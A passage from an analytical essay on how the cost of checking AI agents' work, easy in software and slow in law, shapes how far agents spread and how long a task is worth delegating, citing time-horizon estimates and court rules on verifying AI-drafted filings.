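The figure probably exaggerates the concentration, because a coding agent may open files and run tests hundreds of times during one task, and each action is counted separately. Anthropic attributes the concentration to developers being the first to adopt agents. In that case, other fields should follow as they learn to use the tools. But developers can also run a program to see whether it works, while a lawyer or strategist may have to wait months to see whether their work succeeded. Catalini and colleagues point out that the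 first widely used AI products wrote chat replies, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge within seconds. If ease of checking is the main reason for the concentration, agents will spread more slowly to fields where nobody can test the result.

Automatic tests seem to greatly increase what agents can do alone. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates that in March 2026, public models had a 50% time horizon between a month and several years on easy-to-verify software tasks. A working month is about 170 hours, so even the low end of that range is about 14 times Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours on METR's broader set of tasks. Part of the difference comes from the budget Redwood allowed agents, which was comparable to the cost of a human doing the work. Redwood also believes the horizon at 90% reliability is much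 shorter.

Outside software, agents may therefore have shorter horizons, and their work may take longer to check. Checking a legal brief, for example, might take 60% of the task's length instead of 25%. In the half-life cost model, that change reduces the longest task worth delegating from 6.9 hours to about 2.5. If the agent's horizon is also two hours instead of four, the limit falls to about an hour and a quarter.

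These figures apply only if people check the agents' work. Where they don't, agents could spread just as fast as in software, but with more undetected errors. Sullivan & Cromwell's motion suggests that people can skip checking even at a prestigious firm in a field where mistakes are embarrassing and public.

Checking costs also vary within a field, so sector averages may be less useful than the details of particular tasks. Frey cites a field study in which an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% in customer support, where requests are standardized and answers are easy to evaluate. In a legal brief, a program can confirm that every cited case exists, but a lawyer has to judge whether the cases support the argument. A federal judge in Texas now requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any AI-drafted language by traditional legal research. Under that rule, a faster writing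 tool saves little research time. The rule also makes it harder for a firm to leave the checking to opposing counsel.
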